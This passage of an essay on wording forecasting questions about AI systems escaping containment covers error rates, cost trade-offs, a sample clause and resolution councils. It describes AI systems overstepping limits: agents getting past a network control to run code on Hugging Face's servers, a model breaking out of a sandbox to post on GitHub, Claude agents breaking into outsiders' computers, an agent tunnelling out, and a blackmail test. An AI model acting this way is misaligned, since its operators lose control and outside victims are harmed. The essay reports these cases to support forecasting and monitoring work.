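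| Correct forecast, P(YES) | 13% | 39% |
| Chance that the event happened, after a YES | 90% | 73% |
| Chance that the event happened, after a NO | 21% | 2% |
| Chance that the question resolves wrongly | 19% | 12% |

The fourth and fifth rows show how likely it is that an escape happened, given a YES or a NO. The strict clause resolves YES about 13% of the time, and real events account for about 12 of those 13 percentage points, so a YES is about 90% likely to be right. But the clause also misses real events worth 18 of the roughly 87 points that resolve NO, which leaves a 21% chance that an escape happened anyway. A NO therefore lowers a reader's estimate only from 30% to 21%.

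Adding requirements usually makes a YES more trustworthy and a NO less so. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern for medical diagnoses that require two positive tests, but warns that it can fail. It fails for a question when a requirement excludes real events but not false alarms. Most of the test cases happened in evaluations, so excluding all evaluations might reduce the share of real escapes counted from 80% to 20%. If the false alarms came from misreported events outside tests, and so stayed at 2%, a YES would be only 68% likely to be right.

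The formula gives the correct forecast for people who have read the clauses, but some haven't. Gil thinks bettors on the North Korean missile contract assumed confirmation would follow any launch, so their price was a useful forecast of the launch and they bore the loss themselves. Fortnow (2006), in *A Predictions Markets Mess*, concluded instead that such markets now predict only whether the Defense Department will acknowledge a launch. Both can be right, since bettors who have lost money on a requirement will allow for it next time. An outsider can't easily tell from a price of 13% which kind of bettor set it.

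### When a false alarm costs more than a missed event

The strict clause raises fewer false alarms than the loose one but misses more events, so the choice between them depends on how harmful each mistake is. *Bayesian Receiver Operating Characteristic Estimation of Multiple Tests*, a study of tuberculosis tests in cattle, picks the cutoff for a positive result by minimizing an expected cost. For a resolution clause, the expected cost is the chance of a missed event times the harm from missing it, plus the chance of a false alarm times the harm from raising it.

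In the worked example, switching from the loose clause to the strict one raises the chance of a missed event from 1.5% to 17.9% (16.4 points) and lowers the chance of a false alarm from 10.5% to 1.4% (9.1 points). The strict clause therefore reduces expected harm only if a false alarm is more than 16.4 ÷ 9.1, or about 1.8, times as harmful as a missed event.

A betting site that can't recover its payouts may well be above that ratio. A legislature that has tied an automatic halt on AI deployment to a YES may be too, as may a researcher studying what escapes have in common, whose results a few staged tests could spoil. An official who uses the question as an early warning is probably below it, because checking a false alarm takes only days and an overlooked escape could happen again. A forecasting tournament that weights both mistakes equally has a ratio of 1, so with these numbers it should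 choose the loose clause.

Public health officials make the same choice when they define a disease. *Lesson 1* of a training course by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends a loose definition for rare, dangerous diseases such as plague and anthrax, because officials need to know about every possible case. Any sudden widespread rash is enough for a suspected case of rubella. An investigator looking for the source of a salmonella outbreak should instead count only patients with a positive laboratory test, since including people with other illnesses would confuse the search.

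The break-even ratio also depends on how likely the event is. If the chance of an escape were 10% instead of 30%, the strict clause would be better whenever a false alarm was at least about half as bad as a missed event. At 50%, a false alarm would have to be more than four times as bad. Rare events favor strict clauses because there are fewer real events to miss and more chances for a false alarm. An author who expects escapes to become common should loosen the wording from one year's question to the next.

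Choosing the clause with the best combined accuracy still involves a judgment about how bad a missed event is relative to a false alarm. Medical researchers often measure combined accuracy with Youden's index, which is the share of real cases a test catches plus the share of healthy people it clears, minus one. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* points out that the index implies a weighting of the two errors, which changes with how common the disease is. In the worked example, using the index would mean treating a missed event as 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. An author who intends that weighting should state it, so that readers with other priorities can discount the result.

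### Severe escapes and quiet ones

Multiplying the four percentages was correct only because each applied to events that had already met the earlier requirements. Authors are more likely to estimate separately what share of all escapes would be confirmed, what share would meet the deadline, and so on. Multiplying those estimates assumes that the requirements are independent, meaning that an escape that fails one is no more likely than any other to fail the next.

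That assumption is wrong for escapes. The Hugging Face breach set off alarms at the victim, involved outside investigators and was covered in two long reports within six weeks. The Claude Opus 4.6 break-in went unreported for about eight months and still has no independent confirmation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all escapes are severe and half are quiet.

| | Exclusion | Source | Confirmation | Deadline | All four |
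|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe escapes | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 81% |
| Quiet escapes | 65% | 85% | 45% | 65% | 16% |
| All escapes | 80% | 90% | 70% | 80% | 49% |

The bottom row has the same four percentages as the worked example, but 49% of escapes now meet every requirement instead of 40%, because the same quiet escapes fail several requirements at once. The forecast for the strict question should be 16%. A NO lowers the probability that a severe escape happened from 15% to about 3%, but leaves the probability that a quiet one happened at about 15%.

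Requirements can also work against each other. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives the example of two COVID-19 tests. One detects the virus and the other detects antibodies, which can take weeks to appear, and by then the first test may be negative. Confirmation and the disclosure deadline could conflict in a similar way, since a more thorough investigation is more likely to finish after the deadline. An author who requires better confirmation should therefore also set a later deadline.

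With only the four separate estimates, an author knows that the share of escapes meeting every requirement could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. The share is 20% if no escape fails more than one requirement, and 70% if every escape that fails any requirement also fails confirmation. The correct strict forecast would then range from 7% to 22%.

### How little data there is

Edwards and colleagues think the largest barrier to using their formula may be the lack of good information about a test's error rates. Medical researchers can at least compare a quick test with a better one, but nobody has a complete list of AI escapes to check a resolution clause against.

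The test cases give a rough estimate of the confirmation rate. By early December 2026, both the developer and an independent body had confirmed two of the five cases that nobody had arranged. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) estimates error rates from small samples by first treating every rate as equally likely. The same method gives a 95% interval of about 12% to 78% for two cases out of five. Replacing the 70% in the worked example with those two values gives strict forecasts of 3% and 15%. That range is probably too high, since the five cases are known only because somebody disclosed them.

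Incident databases are incomplete, so they don't fill the gap. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain that an incident enters a database only if somebody detects the harm, attributes it to AI, records it and reports it, and the database then includes the report. They argue that the biases at these stages multiply, which favors dramatic events in English-speaking countries. When they wrote, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor held 9,218, so even the number of known incidents depends heavily on the database. They treat such counts as a minimum.

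Other fields suggest how large the share of unrecorded events can be. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, cites research in Queensland, Australia, which found no matching police record for about two-thirds of road injuries. Break-ins by AI agents are very different from car crashes, but if they went unrecorded as often, even the loose clause would catch only about 32% of them, because no wording can capture an event that nobody noticed. The chance that an escape had happened despite a NO on the loose question would then be 26% instead of 2%.

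Epidemiologists sometimes use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the share of cases missing from their records. They compare two incomplete lists and use the share of names on the first that also appear on the second to estimate how complete the second is. Anthropic's searches of its own records allow a crude version of this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search found three incidents, and a much wider one later found those three and a fourth. Because the second search found all three of the earlier incidents, its estimated completeness is 100%, which gives a total of four. This estimate assumes that the two searches were independent and that every incident was equally easy to find. *Counting the Uncounted* identifies these as the two assumptions that fail most often. Anthropic used AI agents for both searches,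 so an incident that the agents tend to misread could be missing from both lists.

The evidence on how often resolvers make mistakes is slightly better. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, an expert rechecked 100 questions that AI models had resolved and found four errors: a false YES, a false NO and two questions that should have been annulled. The questions were mostly about politics, economics and the courts. The hardest to resolve included those that required showing that a little-reported event had not happened, which a NO on an escape question also requires. The check also didn't measure the false alarms that occur when a resolver correctly applies a loose clause.

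With so little data, an author should run the formula with a low and a high value for each estimate and publish the range of results. If one clause has a lower loss across the whole range, the choice between clauses doesn't depend on the exact estimates.

### Asking a strict and a loose question together

An author who can't choose between the two can ask both. *Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends a portfolio of questions because the questions experts can resolve rigorously are often not the ones that matter most for policy. Disease investigators similarly sort cases into confirmed, probable and possible. According to CDC's *Lesson 6*, they often count all three at first and drop the weaker categories later, when they test a specific explanation.

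A pair is easiest to interpret if the questions differ in only one requirement. This pair differs in confirmation:

The strict version is "Will the developer and an independent body both confirm, by December 31, 2028, that an AI system broke into an outsider's computers in 2027?" The loose version is "Will the developer, the victim or an independent body report, by December 31, 2028, that an AI system broke into an outsider's computers in 2027?"

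Any event that resolves the strict question YES also resolves the loose one YES, so the strict forecast should never be higher. The gap between the forecasts is the chance that only the loose question resolves YES. In the worked example, the gap is about 26 percentage points, of which 16 come from real events that the strict clause misses and 9 from false alarms that it excludes (the parts don't add up because of rounding). This split can't be calculated from the gap alone. If the loose question resolved YES and the strict one NO, there would still be about a 64% chance that an escape had happened.

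None of the developers' admissions in 2026 has proved false, so more of this pair's gap is probably due to missing confirmation than to false reports.

Changes in the gap between the two forecasts also help show what forecasters expect. If both forecasts rise together, forecasters probably think an escape has become more likely. If only the strict one rises, perhaps because a new law requires outside investigations, they expect the same number of escapes but better confirmation. If the strict forecast were 5%, a reader might still estimate a 30% chance of an escape and a 2% false alarm rate for the strict question. For those figures to be consistent, forecasters would have to believe that only 12% of real escapes would meet the strict requirements.

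A small gap between two forecasts may mean nothing, since prices differ even for equivalent questions. In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) matched questions across ten betting platforms and found that prices for equivalent questions differed by 2% to 4% on average. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* discusses two Metaculus questions about weaker and stronger forms of AI. Commenters there suggest that a gap can also arise because different people answered each question or because some forgot to update. One adds that the difference between two medians need not equal the median of individual differences. A site can avoid most of these problems by showing both questions on one page, asking each person for both forecasts at once, and calculating the gap for each person.

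Gil warns that extra questions divide forecasters' attention, though similar questions share much of the same research. Two questions are sensible for most authors. A third is worthwhile if a second requirement, such as the exclusion of tests, is also in dispute. If a single pair changed both requirements, the author couldn't tell which one had caused the gap.

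## A complete clause applied to the test cases

The rules from the earlier sections fit into one question of about 370 words. The middle column of the table gives the full text in order, and the right-hand column gives the error each sentence prevents. The "operator" is whoever was running the AI system, so the same wording covers a developer's own test, an outside tester's exercise or a hobbyist's copy of an open-weight model.

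| Part | Text of the question | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Will an AI system break out of its containment and use computers without permission in 2027? | Forecasters read only the title and expect any AI hacking incident to count |
| Event | This question resolves YES if an AI system affects a computer system by getting past a working technical control that its operator (whoever was running it) had put in place to contain it. | A false alarm from a test in which somebody left the internet connection open |
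| | It affects a system when, without the owner's permission, it runs code there, reads private data, changes or deletes data, or uses somebody else's account. | A false alarm from ordinary browsing |
| | Agents that share a way out count as one AI system. | A missed event because one agent found the exit and another did the damage |
| Exclusions | An event does not count if every affected system was built for the test or belonged to someone who had agreed to that use of it. | A false alarm from a staged scene |
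| | An act does not count if a person asked for it against that particular system. | A false alarm from people who use an AI as a hacking tool |
| | An unknown fact can neither satisfy the definition nor trigger an exclusion. | A guess by the resolver where the records are silent |
| Sources | The resolver takes the facts from primary sources, meaning documents by the operator, the developer, the owner of an affected system, or an investigator or official body that examined the original records. | A false alarm from a headline |
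| | If these conflict, the source with the most direct access to the relevant records prevails. | A win for the less informed source |
| | The latest version published before resolution counts unless its publisher has disowned it. | An outcome based on a first report that its author later corrected |
| | Original news reporting based on documents or a named witness may fill gaps. | A missed event that only reporters uncover |
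| | Only this question's definitions decide whether the facts count, whatever words a source uses. | A dispute over who called the event an "escape" |
| Confirmation | One of the following must state that the required acts took place: the operator, the developer, an independent body that examined the system's logs, or the owner of an affected system together with an independent investigator. | A false alarm from one outsider's mistake, or a missed event when the developer keeps quiet |
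| | Silence counts neither as confirmation nor as denial. | A developer blocks a YES by declining to comment |
| Dates | The last required act must take place between January 1 and December 31, 2027 (UTC). | A dispute over an escape that runs past New Year |
| | Its first public report must appear by December 31, 2028. | A missed event that comes to light months later |
| | The resolver rules on each reported event 45 days after that report, and may wait another 45 if a primary source disputes a deciding fact. | A YES before anyone knows whose model it was |
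| | An unconfirmed event stays open until the deadline, and NO becomes final once the deadline and any wait have passed. | A final NO that a later disclosure would contradict |
| Resolver | The site's administrators resolve the question and name the sentence that decided it. | A bare ruling that teaches forecasters nothing about the next case |
| | If this text does not settle a case, three people named before the question opened decide it by majority. | A rule that somebody improvises after seeing the event |

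The source and confirmation rules here are shorter than in the earlier samples and don't define an independent body. An author can put the longer versions in the fine print, where Metaculus suggests putting detail that would clutter a question.

### How the question would have resolved

To test the question on past events, suppose it had opened on January 1, 2025, with an event window covering 2025 and 2026 and a disclosure deadline of December 31, 2027. Each row treats its case as the only one reported.

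| Case | Outcome | Deciding document | Date of the ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The blackmail test | NO | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 | July 2025 | It affected no real system |
| The requested escape | NO | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview | By mid-June 2026 | The model only sent an email and posted on public websites |
| The GitHub post | NO | OpenAI's July 20 account of long-horizon models | September 3, 2026 | The model got past a control, but only to post publicly |
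| The Hugging Face breach | YES | OpenAI's technical report of August 26 | August 30, 2026 | Agents got past a working control and ran code on Hugging Face's servers |
| The Claude break-ins | NO | Anthropic's July 30 report; its September assessment for the fourth incident | September 13, 2026; October 24 for the fourth | No working control stood in the way |
| The AISI incident | NO | AISI's incident report | September 18, 2026 | AISI had given the agents internet access |
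| The ROME tunnel | NO | The Alibaba team's technical report | By mid-February 2026 | Nobody has explained what the agent got past |

If all seven cases were considered, the question would have resolved YES on August 30, 2026, making the September and October rulings unnecessary. Without the Hugging Face breach, it would still be open, because a NO ruling on one event doesn't rule out another that nobody has disclosed yet.

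The YES is fairly secure. A forecaster holding NO could argue that the agents bypassed no control because OpenAI had let them use Artifactory, but the blocked attempt of July 9 shows that the control was working. The report with that detail appeared only four days before the ruling date. If it had appeared after that date, the resolver could probably have relied on OpenAI's July 28 update, which had already named Artifactory as the escape route.

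Readers are most likely to object to the NO on the GitHub post. The model deliberately broke out of its sandbox, which many people would call an escape. The post still resolves NO because the question also requires an act without the computer owner's permission, and GitHub lets the public submit code. A question writer who wants to count such cases can add, "Publishing material outside the control, against the operator's instructions, also counts." The GitHub post would then resolve YES, but the requested escape would still resolve NO because Anthropic doesn't report telling the model not to post.

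The ROME ruling depends on whether a working control was in place, and that fact is missing. Alibaba's team says the agent went outside its intended sandbox, and a resolver who took this as proof of a working control would rule YES. If the team published its firewall settings before the disclosure deadline, the resolver could reverse the ruling.

The NO on the Claude break-ins will look wrong to anyone who is mainly concerned with the victims. Those readers need a different question.

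### A variant for unauthorized access

An author can turn the escape question into one about unauthorized access by replacing its title and first sentence:

> Will an AI system use an outsider's computers without permission in 2027? This question resolves YES if an AI system affects a computer system that belongs to neither its developer nor its operator, or if it sends code to an outsider and the code was written to affect such a computer system.

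The Hugging Face breach would again resolve YES on August 30, 2026. On their own, the Claude break-ins would resolve YES on September 13 and the AISI incident on September 18. The other four cases would stay NO. In the ROME case, Alibaba owned the training machines, and nobody knows who owned the address at the end of the tunnel.

The words about sending code are meant to cover the AISI incident, in which Mythos 5 sent real people files containing harmful code. Without those words, the ruling might depend on whether GPT-5.6 Sol used "somebody else's account" when it picked up a GitHub token that another AI agent had left in public.

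Without the barrier requirement, the variant could also count crimes that a person ordered. Suppose a criminal tells an AI agent to rob any bank it can find. The escape question would rarely resolve YES on this, because criminals have little reason to build containment for the agent to get past. The variant could, because its exclusion for requested acts covers only requests to act against a particular system. The variant should therefore also exclude an act if a person "told the AI system to choose its own targets." The three YES cases would still count, because the testers had assigned a target in each.

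### Checks before publication

Two people should resolve the seven cases separately, from the documents and without seeing the author's intended answers. For each case, they write down the outcome, the sentence in the clause that decides it, and the passage that supplies the fact. Then they compare their answers.

If the two people disagree on an outcome, the wording needs work. If they agree for different reasons, it may need work too. Both might answer NO on the requested escape, one because a user had asked for the breakout and the other because the model's posts affected nobody's system. But if the model had broken into a hospital on its way out, the first person would probably still answer NO and the second YES. The second would be right, since nobody had asked for an attack on the hospital. The author could add that example to the fine print.

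People who write a rule are poor judges of whether it is clear. Gil describes a bet that Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris made in 2016 on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a cultured meat product for less than $100 by the end of 2021. Near the deadline, it was unclear what counted as "regularly" selling, or even as a restaurant, and the two needed an arbiter.

Next, somebody should argue for the opposite outcome in every case, as a bettor with money at stake would. The best argument for YES on the Claude break-ins is that telling the models they were offline was a form of containment, but the word "technical" already rules that out. For the AISI incident, the advocate could argue that the instructions listed some systems as off limits. The same word rules this out, because a list of forbidden targets doesn't stop an agent from reaching them. If the existing wording doesn't rule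 out an argument, the author should add a sentence to settle it.

The author should also show the title alone to someone new to the question and ask how each case would resolve. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that more precise criteria are more likely to drift from the question people wanted answered. The new reader's answers would probably reveal the mismatch on the GitHub post, and the author could then change either the title or the rules.

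Finally, a language model can apply the draft clause to each test case many times at little cost, and ten runs per case would be a reasonable start. The model should answer YES, NO or "the text does not settle this", and identify the sentence that decided its answer. The author can also change one fact at a time, such as supposing that OpenAI had forgotten to switch on its network controls, and check that the answer changes when it should.

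The runs should use differently worded prompts and, if possible, models from different companies. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* used three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro to resolve 1,499 questions. The two copies with identical prompts gave different answers on 70 questions, while the third, which had a different prompt, differed from each of them on 100 to 102. Ten runs of one prompt could therefore make a draft look clearer than it is.

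### Error rates in automated question writing and resolution

The same paper, by researchers at the forecasting company FutureSearch, is the best recent evidence on how well AI can write and resolve questions. In autumn 2025, AI agents with web access turned 2,500 news articles and company forecasts into 14,073 draft questions. Other agents then rated each draft on quality, ambiguity and whether an AI could resolve it. Only drafts with top marks on all three were kept, and removing duplicates left 1,499.

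Outside forecasters reviewed 149 of the generated questions. They accepted about 75%, found 17% resolvable but trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. So even after an AI check for ambiguity, an expert may find a serious problem in about one question in 12.

The researchers resolved the questions with the three copies of Gemini and brought in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 when the copies disagreed, which happened on 131 questions (8.7%). They estimate an error rate of 4.9% (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%) from the expert's check of 100 outcomes. They also estimate that 3.9% of the questions needed annulment, meaning the site should cancel them without scoring anyone. They put Metaculus' historical rate at about 8%.

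The system was bad at identifying questions that should be annulled. The expert thought three of the 100 should be, and the system annulled one of them. The Gemini copies alone would not have annulled any question in the full set. They tended to rely on the text of search results without checking whether the question allowed that source.

An older experiment had similar results. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) used a model with internet access to check questions generated from news articles, and reported accuracy above 95%. Half of the discrepancies came from contradictory information online, which left even the researchers unsure of the right answer. They could discard a question if the model failed to resolve it or disagreed with the original article, but a forecasting site can't easily drop a question that people have already forecast on.

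An error rate of 5% is probably too optimistic for AI escapes. The FutureSearch researchers found that agents struggled to extract specific values from long PDF documents, and an escape question may depend on such documents. The Gemini copies also wrongly resolved a question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list, because they took a lack of search results as evidence that it hadn't. A resolver who accepted an AI's NO on an escape question could make the same mistake.

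Newer models will probably do better, and the choice of model mattered in this study. When asked whether a government web page had listed certain grants during a set period, Gemini relied on the page's "last updated" date. Depending on its prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 either recognized that it couldn't verify the answer or found archived copies of the page from that period.

For now, an AI is more useful for finding the relevant passages than for giving the final ruling. Even with AI assistance, the expert in the FutureSearch study needed an average of 13 minutes per question, and up to 55 minutes for the hardest. An escape question is likely to be among those that take longer.

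### When a case arrives that the text did not foresee

Suppose a model gets internet access by persuading an engineer that a task requires it, without exploiting any software flaw. The engineer switches off a working firewall, and the model then breaks into a company. The sample question doesn't settle whether the model "got past" the firewall.

The site could clarify the question, ask a panel to decide, or annul it. The four main forecasting and betting sites have different rules for this.

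| Site | Clarifying an open question | Who decides a hard case | If the outcome can't be determined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Administrators may clarify, mainly when the question is new, its criteria conflict, or the change adds detail without altering the meaning much | The administrators, or a Resolution Council for a few important questions | Ambiguous if the facts are unclear, Annulled if the question is; the site scores neither |
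| Manifold | The creator should clarify criteria that are vague or that events have overtaken | The creator; if the creator is inactive, three moderators who must all agree | N/A, which cancels the question |
| Polymarket | The site may post "Additional context", which cannot change the question's fundamental intent | After two disputes, a vote by holders of a crypto token called UMA | Its resolution rules mention no cancellation |
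| Kalshi | The exchange may replace a source and change related terms after trading begins | A committee with full discretion, whose decision is final | Payment at the last traded price, or a split that the committee considers fair |

The Kalshi row follows Kalshi's January 2025 rulebook, which the exchange amended in March 2026 to cover the death of a person a contract is about.

The sample question's last two sentences need adapting to each site. Metaculus does not let a question give authority to its author or to other community members, so the three-person panel would have to be one of the site's own Resolution Councils. On Manifold, the creator would have to promise to follow the panel.

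Polymarket needs the most care. Anyone can propose an outcome there by putting up a bond, typically $750, according to Polymarket. If nobody disputes the proposal within two hours, it becomes final. Two hours isn't long enough to read a technical report, and even a fully disputed resolution takes only four to six days, so the rules have to include the 45-day wait from the start. A proposer who acts too early then risks losing the bond.

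#### Clarification

A clarification is fairest when nobody yet knows whom it will help. If a forecaster asks about the persuaded engineer in the question's first week, the author can add "by any means, including by persuading a person" with little harm. Once a model has persuaded an engineer, adding the same words would decide the outcome. Metaculus demands stronger evidence for complaints first raised after a question has closed, which gives forecasters a reason to raise problems early.

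A Polymarket dispute in 2026 concerned whether the company Strategy would sell any Bitcoin by May 31. On June 1, the company disclosed sales from the last week of May. According to MEXC, a crypto exchange that cites the news site CoinDesk, Polymarket then added a clarification that confirmation from outside the question's time frame did not qualify. The question, with about $79 million at stake, resolved NO, although the sales had taken place in time. A separate disclosure deadline in the original question would have settled the matter before anyone bet.

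#### Annulment

Annulling the question may seem the fairest response to an unforeseen case, because nobody loses points over someone else's bad wording. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a contract and argues that if two careful readers reasonably understood the criteria differently, either outcome would be unfair to one reader.

But a forecaster can exploit the possibility of annulment. A commenter on Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* describes a bettor who notices an ambiguity, says nothing and bets on the side with the higher payoff. If the creator rules the other way, the bettor demands a cancellation. Annulment would also remove the strangest escapes from a site's record, which may be the ones people could learn most from.

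The sample question leaves little room for an Ambiguous resolution or an annulment. Under Metaculus' default rules, a case like the ROME tunnel might resolve as Ambiguous because the facts are unclear. The rule on unknown facts resolves it as NO instead, so a developer's vague report can't cancel the whole question. The disclosure deadline also gives the question a clear way to reach NO, and Metaculus may annul a question that lacks one. Without a deadline, an escape question could stay open forever in case evidence of a hidden event emerged.

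Settling at Kalshi's last traded price avoids cancellation but doesn't determine whether the event counted. If YES last traded at 40 cents, a YES share would pay 40 cents. The price could also reflect what traders expected the committee to do.

The death of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in February 2026 showed how much a contract's resolution depends on whether its wording anticipates the case. Breen's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* compares how four sites handled contracts on whether Khamenei would leave or stay in office. PredictIt asked whether he would vacate the office by May 1, and resolved YES. Gemini, an exchange unrelated to Google's AI model, asked whether he would remain, and resolved NO. Polymarket's contract led to a dispute over whether credible reports had reached a consensus by its deadline. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors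 in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026) reports that traders had wagered more than $115 million on it.

Kalshi's rules had always provided for payment at the last price before a death, but many traders expected the market to resolve YES and were angry when it didn't. The company refunded fees and net losses. The sample title mentions containment to avoid a similar surprise.

### Resolution councils and the limits of discretion

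Metaculus reserves its Resolution Councils for questions that might rank among the top 1% on the site for impact, and an escape question could plausibly qualify. A council can consist of a single person, and Metaculus may replace a member who becomes unavailable.

*AI safety forecasting questions* relies on a council for many of its questions, but notes that a council asked how much risk of human extinction a very large training run would bring "wouldn't necessarily have more information than other forecasters", so its answer would be just another opinion. This matters less for an escape, because by the time the council meets, it can read logs and reports that didn't exist when people made their forecasts.

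The stronger objection is that forecasters would have to predict how the council would rule. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance of an escape that clearly meets the rules, and a further 20% chance that the only notable event will be something like the Claude break-ins, which the rules exclude. Under fixed rules, the right forecast is 10%. If a council could overrule the text, the forecast could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, depending on how lenient its members seemed. Two forecasters who agreed completely about AI could then be 20 points apart, and a reader wouldn't know why.

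On the other hand, fixed rules can miss something that everyone would call an escape. A clause that required the model to exploit "a software flaw", for example, could have excluded the case of the persuaded engineer. A council with the power to overrule the text would let such an event count. An author who wants that protection could require the council's vote to be unanimous, as Manifold does when its moderators interpret an unclear question whose creator has disappeared.

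The sample question's panel has a narrower job, because it can fill gaps in the text but cannot overrule it. The panel could count the persuaded engineer but not the Claude break-ins, even if all three members thought it should. This limit is acceptable because the question writer can also ask the variant, which does count the break-ins. If an event occurs that the writer did not anticipate in either question, the panel may have to exclude it even when it should count, but forecasters at least know which rules apply.

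Before forecasting opens, the panel can make its decisions easier to predict by publishing its rulings on the seven cases and on a few invented ones, such as the persuaded engineer. The panel should cite the sentence each ruling relies on. If the members can't agree on a case at that stage, the author can still change the wording without being unfair to anyone.
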